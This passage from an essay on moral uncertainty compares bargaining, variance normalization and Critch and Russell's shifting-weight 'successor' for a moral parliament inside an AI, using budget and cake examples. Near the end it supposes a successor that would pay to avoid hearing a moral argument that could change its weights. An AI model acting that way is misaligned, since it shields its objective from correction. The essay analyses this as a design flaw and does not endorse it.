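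Theories may not share a scale, so some philosophers construct one from the spread of each theory's utilities. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue that the most plausible way to give every theory an equal say is to equalize the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's utilities from their mean. To do this, the designers divide each theory's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and use the credences as weights. Multiplying a theory's utilities by a million also multiplies its standard deviation by a million, so this method is as resistant to inflated numbers as Nash bargaining.

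The table compares the rules for the budget with diminishing returns. For variance normalization, it counts every possible split equally.

| Rule | Weight ratio, human-centred to all-animals | Share spent on people |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining, both get nothing without a deal | 2 to 1 | 80% |
| Nash bargaining, random dictator without a deal | about 3 to 1 | about 90% |
| Variance normalization | 4 to 1 | 94% |
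| Expected choiceworthiness, both causes on an equal scale | 4 to 1 | 94% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, animals worth ten times as much | 1 to 2.5 | 14% |

Nash bargaining and variance normalization often agree. In the three-option example, both select B when the first delegate's credence is between 0.3 and 0.7. Above 0.7, variance normalization selects A outright and the second delegate gets nothing, while Nash bargaining keeps some chance of B.

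The two methods also share a weakness, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate with a grant-maker named Abdullah. He splits his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans, and he has four applications to consider.

| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
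| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Neither theory ranks the rat research first, so it should make no difference to the choice among the others. But if Abdullah's credences are equal, variance normalization picks the disease project when the rat research is left out and the cash when it is included. The all-species theory's score of −50 for the rat research raises that theory's variance, so normalizing shrinks the differences between its scores for the other projects. Nash bargaining makes the same switch if the disagreement point is the worst application on each theory. Abdullah can fix both methods by ignoring any application that is not Pareto-optimal when he calculates the variance or sets the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude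 that the methods are about equally good on this point.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a different objection to rules that avoid comparing theories on a common scale, including variance normalization. He argues that these rules can recommend a sequence of choices that every theory ranks below the opposite sequence. This is a problem for an agent that recalculates its scales at each decision. A fixed successor avoids it by setting positive weights once and planning for the whole sequence, because a plan that is worse than another for every delegate has a lower weighted sum.

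### When the successor is indifferent

The weights can support a deal without being enough to make the successor carry it out. In the first budget, every dollar is worth the same to the delegate whose cause receives it. If both delegates get nothing without a deal, the Nash bargaining solution is again an 80–20 split. The gains are 0.8 and 0.2, so the weights are 0.8/0.8 and 0.2/0.2, or 1 each.

With equal weights, a dollar adds the same amount to the successor's total wherever it is spent, so every split of the budget scores 1. The successor would be indifferent between spending everything on animals and carrying out the agreed split. The weights would also have been equal if the credences had been 0.99 and 0.01, so they don't reflect how many seats each delegate had. If the designers made one weight even slightly larger, the successor would spend the entire budget on that delegate's cause.

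On the graph from the last section, the frontier here is a straight line, so the line whose slope gives the weights lies along the whole frontier instead of touching it at a single point. The same happens whenever the delegates agree on a lottery. In the three-option example with a credence of 0.8, A, B and every lottery between them tie.

Diminishing returns remove the tie, as in the 80–20 split with weights of two to one, so how serious the problem is depends on the AI's budget. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that a donor whose wealth is small compared with world spending on a cause can reasonably expect constant returns. An AI would then often face ties if its budget were modest, and less often if it controlled a large part of world spending.

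As in the city example, the delegates could write their agreement into the successor's instructions. The designers could also build a successor that maximizes the Nash product, which would always choose the 80–20 split. But that successor would not maximize a weighted sum of utilities, and it would violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom about mixing lotteries. For example, if the credences were equal, spending everything on people and spending everything on animals would each have a product of zero, but a coin toss between them would have a product above zero.

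This machine would also be indifferent between splitting the budget 80–20 and holding a lottery with an 80% chance of spending everything on people and a 20% chance of spending everything on animals, because each delegate has the same expected utility either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that donors who want to split their money would be just as happy with the lottery, and they count this against the bargaining approach.

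### A verdict that softened

In the 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. Their two main reasons were that bargaining is indifferent between compromises and gambles, and that its results change with the number of decisions the delegates settle together. They thought the best remaining argument for bargaining was its resistance to fanaticism. In her slides, Greaves likewise calls the Nash approach "if anything slightly inferior".

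The article published in 2024 is more favourable to bargaining than the draft. In the abstract, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is an open question whether bargaining is better than a version of expected choiceworthiness with scales based on each theory's own utilities. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the article as saying that bargaining is not obviously superior, but "neither is it clearly inferior". The article keeps the draft's objections, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt now seem to give them less weight. The Global Priorities Institute's page for the working paper still has the older abstract, in which they tentatively prefer expected choiceworthiness.

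Their comparison is about which method a morally uncertain agent should follow, but delegates deciding whether to accept a successor only need to know whether they would do better with it than without it. In the budget with constant returns, both variance normalization and expected choiceworthiness on an equal scale give the all-animals delegate nothing. If that delegate could expect even a small share from a continuing parliament, it would refuse either set of weights. The Nash bargaining solution never leaves a delegate below the disagreement point. If every delegate has a veto, it is therefore the easiest of these rules to agree on, provided the successor's instructions also settle the ties.

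## The case for a successor whose weights follow the evidence

A successor with fixed weights suits delegates who agree on the probabilities. Delegates who disagree would each expect to gain from betting against one another, but a fixed successor can't settle those bets, because its weights stay the same whoever turns out to be right. For them, the argument for closing the parliament supports a successor whose weights shift with the evidence.

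Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how those weights have to change. He considered two parties who build one machine to act for both, such as a couple with a household robot, or two countries that might otherwise race to build military AI. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restated the result and called the parties principals. The delegates in a moral parliament can be the principals, as long as each has beliefs and a utility function.

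### Betting on a cake

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between two people, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer the bet to an even split.

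Alice and Bob can't both be right. Under the bet, one of them gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas an even split gives them 20 each. If red and green are equally likely, the bet gives each of them only 15 on average. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement that rests on differences in both tastes and beliefs. Whether such agreement deserves respect is a separate question from whether Alice and Bob would agree to the bet.

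No robot with fixed weights can give both Alice and Bob an expected 27. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Whatever the cake's colour, the robot splits it if r is between one third and two thirds, gives it all to Alice if r is higher, and gives it all to Bob if r is lower. When r is exactly two thirds, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Alice. The robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Bob would still never get more than half a cake, which is worth 20.

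A robot whose weights change with the evidence can settle the bet. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each, and the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to the colour it sees.

| Colour | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Score: all to Alice | Score: split | Score: all to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.45 | 0.05 | 13.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Green | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

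The robot gives someone the whole cake only if that person has more than twice the other's weight. If Alice were 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the winner would have one and a half times the loser's weight, so the robot would split the cake. Alice and Bob would both agree to this, because each values a 60% chance of the whole cake at 18 and a certain half at 20.

### The Pareto-optimal control theorem

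Critch and Russell describe each principal's view of the world as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. The agent can't directly see what state the world is in. At each step, it receives an observation and chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action.

The principals must agree on what the agent can observe, what it can do and how many steps it has. They may disagree about everything else in the model, including how the world moves between states and how those states relate to observations. Each principal's utility function scores the whole sequence of states, so a principal can care about how things happen as well as how they end.

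The agent's policy may depend on everything it has seen and done. The agent can also choose between complete policies by lottery before it starts and then follow the winner throughout. These lotteries mean that the graph used in the case for a fixed successor has no dents here either. The only change is that each axis now shows one principal's expected utility according to that principal's own beliefs. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes

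w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and add up to 1. E₁[U₁] is the utility that the first principal expects, calculated with the first principal's probabilities, and E₂[U₂] is the same for the second. Conversely, any policy that maximizes such a sum is Pareto-optimal if both weights are positive. If one weight is zero, the policy might miss chances to help that principal at no cost to the other.

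The next step in the proof is to treat the weights as probabilities, as if a coin landed heads with probability w₁ and tails with probability w₂. If it lands heads, the world works as the first principal believes, and the agent should maximize that principal's utility. If it lands tails, the same is true of the second principal. The agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. Its expected utility in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum above, so a policy that is optimal for the imaginary problem is Pareto-optimal for the real principals.

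It is then easy to find what the agent should do at each step. In a single decision problem, an optimal agent picks the action with the highest expected utility given what it has seen so far. Here that expected utility is the first principal's expectation times the probability of heads, plus the second principal's expectation times the probability of tails. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads after some observations is

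w₁P₁ / (w₁P₁ + w₂P₂)

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two principals gave to those observations at the start. The probability of tails has the same denominator. Since the denominator is the same for every action, the agent can ignore it and choose the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[U₂]

with both expectations now updated on what it has observed. Critch and Russell call this the Pareto-optimal control theorem. A policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it follows this rule at every step for some initial weights, with the same qualification about weights of zero. The theorem extends to any number of principals.

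P₁ and P₂ are conditional on the agent's own actions, so a principal gains weight by predicting what the agent will see, not what it will do. Changes in weight multiply across observations, so if one principal gives three times as much probability as the other to each of two observations in a row, its relative weight rises ninefold. A principal who gave zero probability to an observation that then occurs permanently loses all its weight.

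The agent also uses each principal's own beliefs to judge what would benefit that principal. If Alice wrongly thinks that a medicine works, the agent will count it as a benefit to her until updating her beliefs on the agent's observations changes that estimate. In the meantime, her mistake may also reduce her weight.

### Why it is still a single maximizer

In the coin problem, a successor with shifting weights is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer, even though its goal seems to keep changing. It has one fixed set of initial probabilities, which covers both the coin and the world, and one fixed utility function, which equals the first principal's if the coin lands heads and the second's if it lands tails. The weights shift because the agent updates its probability of heads as evidence comes in. The principals take no votes after the start, and the agent has no reason to abandon its plan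 halfway through.

The agent will even give up points to find out whose forecasts are better. Suppose the cake is in a box and the robot can give up points to look inside before dividing it. With weights of 0.5 each, splitting the cake unseen scores 20. Looking first and settling the bet has an expected score of 27, so the robot would give up as much as 7 points to look. Alice wouldn't give up anything to learn the colour of a cake she owned, and neither would Bob. A successor with fixed weights wouldn't give up any points to settle this bet either, because the colour can't change which division scores highest.

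Critch also considers taking the imaginary coin more seriously, as a hidden fact that determines both how the world works and which utility function is correct. He finds this reading unnatural because it ties "is" to "ought", while the principals themselves may keep their beliefs and values entirely separate. But he suggests that a person who behaved this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question when they were in fact settling a bet.

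### When the delegates share the AI's beliefs

If Alice and Bob are both 90% sure the cake will be red, a red cake multiplies both weights by 0.9 and a green one multiplies both by 0.1. The ratio between the weights never changes, so the robot always splits the cake. Critch and Russell prove the general version as a corollary. Principals with the same beliefs assign the same probability to what the agent observes, so P₁ and P₂ cancel and the agent maximizes a sum with fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

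The case for shifting weights needs delegates who disagree about the facts. But the obvious design for a moral parliament inside one AI gives every delegate the AI's own factual credences. The delegates would disagree about whether the welfare of hens matters but not about whether a vaccine for hens works. They would all assign the same probability to any piece of evidence, so every likelihood ratio would be 1, and a successor with shifting weights would behave exactly like one with fixed weights.

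Suppose the human-centred and all-animals delegates do disagree about how likely something is. They are dividing the same budget as before, with diminishing returns, where a fixed weight ratio of 2 to 1 led to an 80–20 split. The human-centred delegate thinks there is a 30% chance that next winter will be unusually cold, while the all-animals delegate thinks the chance is 60%. The weather doesn't affect what the money can achieve. The delegates could still agree on a successor that waits until the end of the winter and starts with weights in a ratio of 2.2 to 1.

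| Winter | Weight ratio, human-centred to all-animals | Share spent on people |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 1.1 to 1 | 55% |
| Not cold | 3.85 to 1 | 94% |

The human-centred delegate expects a utility of about 9.0 from this arrangement, compared with 8.9 from the fixed split. The all-animals delegate expects about 5.0, compared with 4.5. Both would vote for it. After a cold winter, the AI would spend almost half its budget on animals, although it would have learned nothing about whether animals matter or how to help them.

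An AI with its own forecast of the winter could avoid this by giving that forecast to both delegates. Critch and Russell rule out this remedy by assuming that the principals know each other's beliefs and still don't want to revise their own, and that the agent can't resolve the disagreement for them.

Aumann's agreement theorem rules out such a disagreement between two people who started from the same prior probabilities and whose current beliefs about the question are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's beliefs, knows that the other knows this, and so on. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch replied that real people don't start from the same prior, because they have different genes and grew up in different cultures. He also doubted that they often have common knowledge of a disagreement, since they may be using the same word for different things.

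His reply about priors is convincing for two countries but much less so for two delegates in one AI, who would normally share the same training and data. His doubt about common knowledge is also a problem for the theorem, which assumes that the principals have it.

In some designs, delegates in one AI might still make different forecasts. Ouwerx and colleagues build each delegate out of AI models, and a designer could use differently trained models for different delegates. An AI might also think that some observations are more likely if a particular moral theory is true. For example, it might expect careful thinkers from different cultures to converge on the true theory. A delegate that took its own theory for granted would then predict more convergence towards that theory than its rivals would. If that convergence happened, the shift in weights would reflect evidence about morality, and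 the imaginary coin would have a real counterpart.

### The frozen-lake simulation

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that follows the theorem. They adapted FrozenLake, a program in which an agent moves around a grid until it reaches a goal, to have two kinds of goal, one for each principal. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20% chance of sending the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

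In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent headed for goal 2 in the top right corner but turned towards goal 1 at the ninth frame, after eight moves. Principal 1 had given eight successes in a row a probability of 1, while Principal 2 had given them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so Principal 1's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the agent slipped on its first move. Principal 1 had thought this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

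Desai and colleagues also estimated when the losing principal would notice it was losing. At each point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations of the rest of the journey in the world the losing principal believed in. In the first run, Principal 2 would have stayed optimistic until the agent turned at the ninth frame, after which Principal 2's expected reward fell sharply. In the second run, Principal 1 would have lost hope after the first slip.

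The simulation confirms that an agent built to the theorem's specification settles bets, which the proof already guaranteed, but it doesn't test whether real parties would accept the deal. One reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, asked for more experiments and for an environment that the agent could only partly observe. Another pointed out that the agent doesn't do reinforcement learning, because the principals supply complete models of the world in advance.

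Critch told Filan in 2020 that the paper had interested individual researchers but had not led to much follow-up work. The more recent results relevant to the idea come from research on financial markets.

### How markets reward accurate traders

Economists had studied much of the same mathematics years earlier, in work on whether markets drive out people who make bad predictions. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that markets do if traders choose their own savings and all discount the future at the same rate. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that in Pareto-optimal divisions of consumption among people with different beliefs, only beliefs and discount rates determine who keeps a share in the long run.

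*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley 2006), a draft written for a European Central Bank conference, gives a simple example. In each period one of two events happens, and traders can buy a security for each event that pays out if that event happens. The traders all save the same fraction of their wealth and divide their savings between the two securities in proportion to the probabilities they give the events. When an event happens, the ratio between two traders' wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, and the successor's weights change in the same way. Blume and Easley compare the market to a Bayesian learner, with the traders' shares of wealth in place of probabilities.

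Small errors are enough to ruin a trader, given time. Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin, and the first puts the chance of heads at 50% while the second puts it at 60%. If half the tosses land heads, the first trader's wealth relative to the second's grows almost eightfold after 100 tosses and about 27,000-fold after 500. A delegate with the same slight bias would lose almost all its weight in a successor that made a few hundred such observations.

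Under the conditions of these results, what a trader wants to buy has no effect on survival, but patience does. In *The Market Organism*, a trader's survival index rises with patience and falls with the inaccuracy of the trader's beliefs. If the trader who says 60% valued next year's consumption at 97% of this year's, and the accurate trader valued it at only 95%, the accurate trader would vanish. A successor could likewise end up serving a less accurate delegate because that delegate's theory gives more weight to the distant future.

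These results also depend on complete markets, in which people can trade on every possible event. Blume and Easley show that the market may fail to select the most accurate traders when some of those trades are unavailable. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gave a counterexample to a theorem in their paper that stated a sufficient condition for a trader's share of wealth to fall to zero.

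*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of trader. Bayesian learners start with a set of possible models of the world and update their credences in them. No-regret learners make no assumptions about how the world works and adjust their investments so that, on average, they do about as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A Bayesian learner whose finite set of models includes the true one drives the no-regret learners out of the market. But if even the closest model in the set is slightly wrong, the Bayesian learner is almost certainly driven out instead. Small random errors in updating also cause the Bayesian learner to be driven out.

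For delegates who learn, the outcome therefore depends on which possibilities they considered at the start. Suppose two delegates consider the same few models, but one initially gives the true model a 50% chance and the other gives it 5%. As evidence accumulates, both come to predict equally well, and the likelihood ratio settles at about ten to one in favour of the first, so the second delegate loses influence but keeps some. If the second had left out the true model, its weight would keep falling towards zero.

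Easley and colleagues suggest modifying Bayesian updating so that no model's probability falls too low to recover if the world changes. A designer could similarly give each delegate a minimum weight. This would protect a delegate that had been unlucky or slightly wrong, but the successor would no longer follow the theorem's rule, so the delegates could generally find another policy that they all expected to be better.

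Rewarding the best forecaster can also waste information. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that a market which selects the single most accurate trader loses the benefit of balancing opposite biases. Suppose one delegate puts the chance that a fair coin lands heads at 60% and another puts it at 38%. Their average of 49% is closer to the truth than either forecast, but a successor whose weights follow the evidence will eventually give almost all the weight to the first delegate, who is slightly more accurate.

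### What the delegates would have to accept

The theorem doesn't determine the initial weights. Critch notes that a policy that serves one party and ignores the other can be Pareto-optimal, though nobody would expect two countries to agree on it. The delegates would still have to bargain over the weights, and they could use the Nash bargaining solution, with each delegate's gain calculated from its own beliefs. If Alice and Bob would split the cake without a deal, the bet gives each a gain of 7, so equal shares of the seats would again mean equal weights.

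Ties can also arise here, as they did with fixed weights. Critch proposes removing them by changing the utility functions slightly, so that the frontier is curved and the successor has a single best policy.

The delegates also need to report their beliefs honestly, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will. One of the conference reviewers thought it did, because a principal does better by supplying an accurate model, but the cake example is an exception. Suppose Alice, who is really 90% sure of red, claims to be only 50% sure, and the initial weights stay equal. If the cake is red, her weight is still five times Bob's and she gets all of it. If it is green, Bob's weight is now only 1.8 times hers, so the robot splits the cake. By her true beliefs, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, 2 more than if she told the truth. Bob expects only 18, less than an even split would give him.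 Inside one AI, the designers might be able to prevent this by reading the delegates' probabilities directly.

Critch does not recommend the theorem as a guide to how people should act. He told Filan that it describes what parties will agree to if they pursue every gain they can see, and that it can lead to bad outcomes. People might sign up to a shared AI because it looks excellent given their beliefs, then lose almost everything because those beliefs were wrong. He sees a conflict between fairness and cooperation, and he would like the parties to share information before they sign. He still values the cooperation, because parties who can't agree on a shared AI may build rival ones and fight. Moral theories inside one AI can't build rival AIs, so this reason for accepting unfair bets is much weaker for them.

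Finally, the theorem assumes that the principals have no control over the agent once it starts. Critch and Russell acknowledge that real principals usually stay around, and that the contract works only if they are still willing to honour it after losing their bets. If the cake is red, Bob gets nothing and would rather have half. If either of them can force an even split after seeing the colour, the loser always will, and both are back to 20.

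## The case for keeping the parliament

Delegates who stay in office after making a deal can break it, as Alice or Bob would after seeing the colour of the cake, but they can also correct it. The best-known reason for keeping them is moral learning, which replacing them with a fixed successor would rule out. When the AI's credences change, it can hold an election to reallocate the parliament's seats to match.

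### Seats that follow the evidence

In the same 2014 discussion that produced the case for a single goal, another participant wrote that the parliament has "a problem regarding time". If it makes one decision at a time, with new seats for each, delegates miss chances to trade across decisions. If it decides everything at once, it is very hard to use and has no obvious way to adjust when the agent learns more about ethics. The participant suggested having delegates bargain over policies that cover each way the credences might change, weighted by probability. That would be messy, but the participant still guessed that deciding everything at once was the better option.

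A small calculation shows whether delegates would want such branches. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.3 in theory A and 0.7 in theory B, and will soon learn whether people who study both theories for years tend to accept A. It gives this result a probability of 0.8 if A is true and 0.4 if B is true, so the overall probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52. By Bayes' rule, this result would raise its credence in A to 0.24/0.52, or about 0.46, and the opposite result would lower it to 0.06/0.48, or 0.125. On average, the AI expects its credence in A to stay at 0.3.

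A delegate who is certain of A expects the favourable result with probability 0.8, so it expects A's share of the seats to rise from 0.30 to an average of 0.39. A delegate who is certain of B gives that result a probability of 0.4, so it expects B's share to rise from 0.70 to an average of 0.74. Each expects to gain seats, so both prefer an election to frozen seats. More generally, any delegate who is certain of its theory, and accepts the AI's view of how likely each result is if that theory is true, expects its share to rise by the variance of the AI's future credence in the theory, divided by the current credence. For A, that is 0.028/0.3, or about 0.09.

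Together, the two delegates expect to hold 113% of the seats, so they are betting against each other as Alice and Bob did. To see what the seats are worth, suppose A and B favour different causes and divide the earlier budget with diminishing returns. Utilities run from 0 to 10, and each cause gets a share equal to the credence in its theory.

| Arrangement | A's share if the result favours A | A's share if it doesn't | Utility A's delegate expects | Utility B's delegate expects |
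|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen seats | 30% | 30% | 5.48 | 8.37 |
| New seats and a new bargain | 46% | 12.5% | 6.14 | 8.55 |
| Shifting-weight successor | 55% | 3% | 6.28 | 8.59 |

The successor in the last row starts with weights of 0.55 for A and 1 for B. It doubles A's relative weight if the result favours A and divides it by three otherwise, matching the likelihood ratios. Both delegates expect more from this successor than from an election because it lets them bet more heavily. Moral learning is therefore a good reason to reject a fixed successor, but not one with shifting weights, provided the delegates can state in advance how likely the evidence is.

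### Delegates who share the AI's doubts

A delegate could also pursue what A values while accepting that A has only a 30% chance of being true. If both delegates share the AI's credences, they both give the favourable result a probability of 0.52, and neither expects to gain seats on average. With constant returns, they would be indifferent to an election. With diminishing returns, they would both oppose it, because an uncertain share is worth less than a certain one. An election would lower the value A's delegate expects from 5.48 to 5.23, and the value B's delegate expects from 8.37 to 8.31.

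These delegates would vote for a fixed successor to avoid elections. Adding branches to the policy wouldn't change their votes, since they would write the same 30–70 split into every branch.

The AI itself would still benefit from an election. Suppose a utility of 10 means the same on both theories, and the AI cares only about the utility that the true theory assigns. It then expects 7.50 with frozen seats and 7.83 with an election, because evidence tends to shift seats towards the true theory. Someone who wants to keep the parliament could conclude that the delegates shouldn't decide whether to hold elections. But this calculation requires a common scale for A and B. An AI that had one could maximize expected choiceworthiness with its latest credences, and would have much less need for a parliament.

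### Arguments nobody foresaw

A branching policy works best for evidence that the delegates can list in advance, such as the results of a survey. It's much harder to plan for an argument that nobody has thought of, because the delegates would have to work out most of it before they could say how convincing it would be. A parliament doesn't need to plan for such an argument, because it can hold an election after the argument comes up.

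The designers could try to give a successor the same ability by telling it to reset its weights whenever its moral reasoning changed its credences. But if it judged its plans by its current weights, it would have a reason to avoid that reasoning. For example, the successor that weights people over animals two to one splits its budget 80–20 between them. By those weights, the 80–20 split scores 22.4 and an even split scores 21.2. If the successor expected an argument to move it to an even split, it would give up as much as 1.1 points to avoid hearing the argument. In a parliament, the human-centred delegate would also want to avoid the argument, but the all-animals delegate would want the AI to hear it.

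A parliament can also make room for a theory that nobody had considered. The shifting-weight successor's usual rule can't do this, because it only multiplies existing weights, and a theory that starts at zero stays at zero. But sitting delegates who were certain of A or B would have no reason to admit a new theory, because it would reduce their share of the seats. If it received 20%, A's share would drop from 30% to 24% and B's from 70% to 56%. The AI therefore needs a separate part, outside the delegates' control, to weigh moral arguments and allocate seats. Much of the benefit of moral learning comes from this part rather than from the bargaining.

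### When a delegate would block an inquiry

Delegates might also prevent the AI from learning in the first place. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, defends a bargaining approach to moral uncertainty but worries that it can't explain why moral information is valuable. His example is a philanthropist with 40% credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60% in one that favours poverty relief. She suspects that studying moral philosophy would leave her at 50% in each. The poverty delegate would lose influence, so it would want to keep her away from the books. (Plant says that the AI safety delegate would object, but on his numbers that delegate gains.)

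The example is flawed because a philanthropist who expects study to bring her credence to 50% should already be at 50%. If her credences are coherent, the possible rises and falls must balance out. The earlier calculation showed that delegates who are certain of their own theories would then all welcome an honest inquiry, though they might still block one for other reasons.

One reason is distrust. A's delegate supports the study of long-term converts only if it thinks the chance of a result in A's favour is above 52%. If it believes the people in the study are prejudiced against A, it might put that chance at 40% even though A is true. It would then expect its share to fall to 26%, so it would vote against the study.

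A delegate may also need a minimum number of seats. Suppose A's delegate cares most about protecting one forest and needs a quarter of the seats to do so. It has 30% now, but it estimates a one-in-five chance that the study would reduce its share to 12.5%. The delegate would refuse the study, even though it expects to gain seats on average.

Delegates can also disagree about how much to pay for the study. If its cost comes out of the budget before they divide the rest, A's delegate would accept a cost of up to 20% of the budget, but B's delegate would accept only 4%. The AI would pay up to 8%, assuming the theories share a scale, so B's delegate would veto a study costing 6% that the AI would want. The delegates could solve this by dividing the cost differently. If the study reduced B's spending by only 3% and A covered the rest of the cost, both delegates would expect to do better than with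 no study.

Plant suggests adding some undecided delegates, who would value moral information because it would help them form a view. They would probably support the study, but they would also have to vote on everything else while undecided. To do that, they would need a way to act under moral uncertainty, which the parliament was supposed to provide.

He also credits Patrick Kaczmarek with the idea that delegates have a reason to look for facts that could win over their rivals. In the vaccine example, the all-animals delegate might fund research on whether vaccinating hens also protects farm workers. A parliament may therefore spend too little on moral philosophy but quite a lot on this kind of research.

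### Theories without a utility function

Both kinds of successor need a utility function for every theory, and some theories don't have one. A very cautious theory, for example, might judge each plan by its worst possible outcome, a rule known as maximin. Its delegate would prefer a guaranteed middling outcome to any gamble between a good outcome and a bad one, however unlikely the bad one is.

No utility function can represent this preference. If the designers give the good, middling and bad outcomes utilities of 10, 9 and 0, the successor will gamble whenever the chance of the bad outcome is below 10%. Raising the middling outcome to 9.9 only lowers that threshold to 1%. Raising it to 10 stops the gambling, but also makes the successor indifferent between the good and middling outcomes.

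Attitudes to risk are common enough in moral thinking that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, includes them in the worldviews in its Moral Parliament Tool. A parliament that votes can easily accommodate a cautious delegate, who only has to choose between options. The Nash bargaining solution, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt formulate it, can't do this because they assume that every theory maximizes expected utility. They say they don't know how to adapt their approach to theories that don't, and that expected choiceworthiness has the same limitation.

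Proportional chances voting creates a different problem for cautious delegates, because the delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winner. In the earlier example, sixty delegates faced forty, and each side's favourite was worth nothing to the other. If the forty were cautious, they would judge the lottery by its worst result, which is 0, and accept a compromise worth only 0.1 to them. Forty ordinary delegates would insist on at least 0.4. The parliament can include a cautious theory, but the other delegates will easily out-bargain its delegates.

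### Bargaining over everything at once

Critics of the parliament can also object that its decisions depend on how many choices the delegates consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She has to choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people.

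| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, they settle each one with a fair coin toss, as in the city example. The expected value is then 0 for both theories, and there is a one-in-four chance that Jenny will kill someone and give the money to homeless people, which is worth −9 to each theory. If they bargain over the two choices together, they agree that Jenny should let two people die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each.

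Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think a usable method should give roughly the same answer however someone divides up the choices, because nobody can consider every future choice at once. Even twenty yes-or-no choices have more than a million possible combinations.

Plant replies that planning a life is complicated even for someone with no moral doubts, so the difficulty is no reason to reject bargaining in principle. He imagines a student with 40% credence in a theory that favours reducing existential risk and 60% in one that favours fighting poverty. If the student's delegates bargained over career and donations separately, they might split the career 60–40, and the student would probably do badly in both fields. If they bargained over both together, the student could specialize in one field and donate more to the other cause. Bargaining over even a small bundle of related choices can therefore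 bring large gains.

The choice is easier for a fixed successor, which can take Jenny's choices one by one and still get the best combination, because under both theories the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts. With equal weights, letting two die beats killing one by 18 points, since utilitarianism loses 1 and common-sense morality gains 19. Reducing extinction risk beats helping homeless people by the same margin, since utilitarianism gains 19 and common-sense morality loses 1.

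The difficulty returns when the delegates set the weights, because the weights depend on what each delegate would gain across all the choices. But the weights could be temporary. The delegates could agree on them for one year, apply them to that year's decisions and then negotiate again. They would get most of the swaps within a year and miss only those between years. Newberry and Ord leave open when a parliament should meet and when it may repeal its own policies, so their version could allow this.

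### Mistakes in the objective

Keeping the delegates' shares separate also limits the damage from errors. In the 80–20 budget example, the successor has weights of two to one. Suppose a new kind of animal project appears after the delegates have fixed those weights, and the all-animals delegate's utility function overstates the project's value tenfold. The successor would cut spending on people from 80% to about 4%. In a parliament that bargained again, the overstatement would give the all-animals delegate no extra influence, so people would keep their 80% and that delegate would waste at most its own 20%.

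A parliament gives less protection against a delegate that misunderstands its own theory. If the designers confuse patients' health with hospital spending, they may build the same mistake into the welfare delegate, which will then always vote for more spending. The delegate can object to a bad formula for welfare only if its own understanding of welfare is more accurate than the formula. That might be possible for a delegate that can read and reason about moral theories, but not for one that consists only of the formula.

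### Parliaments in software

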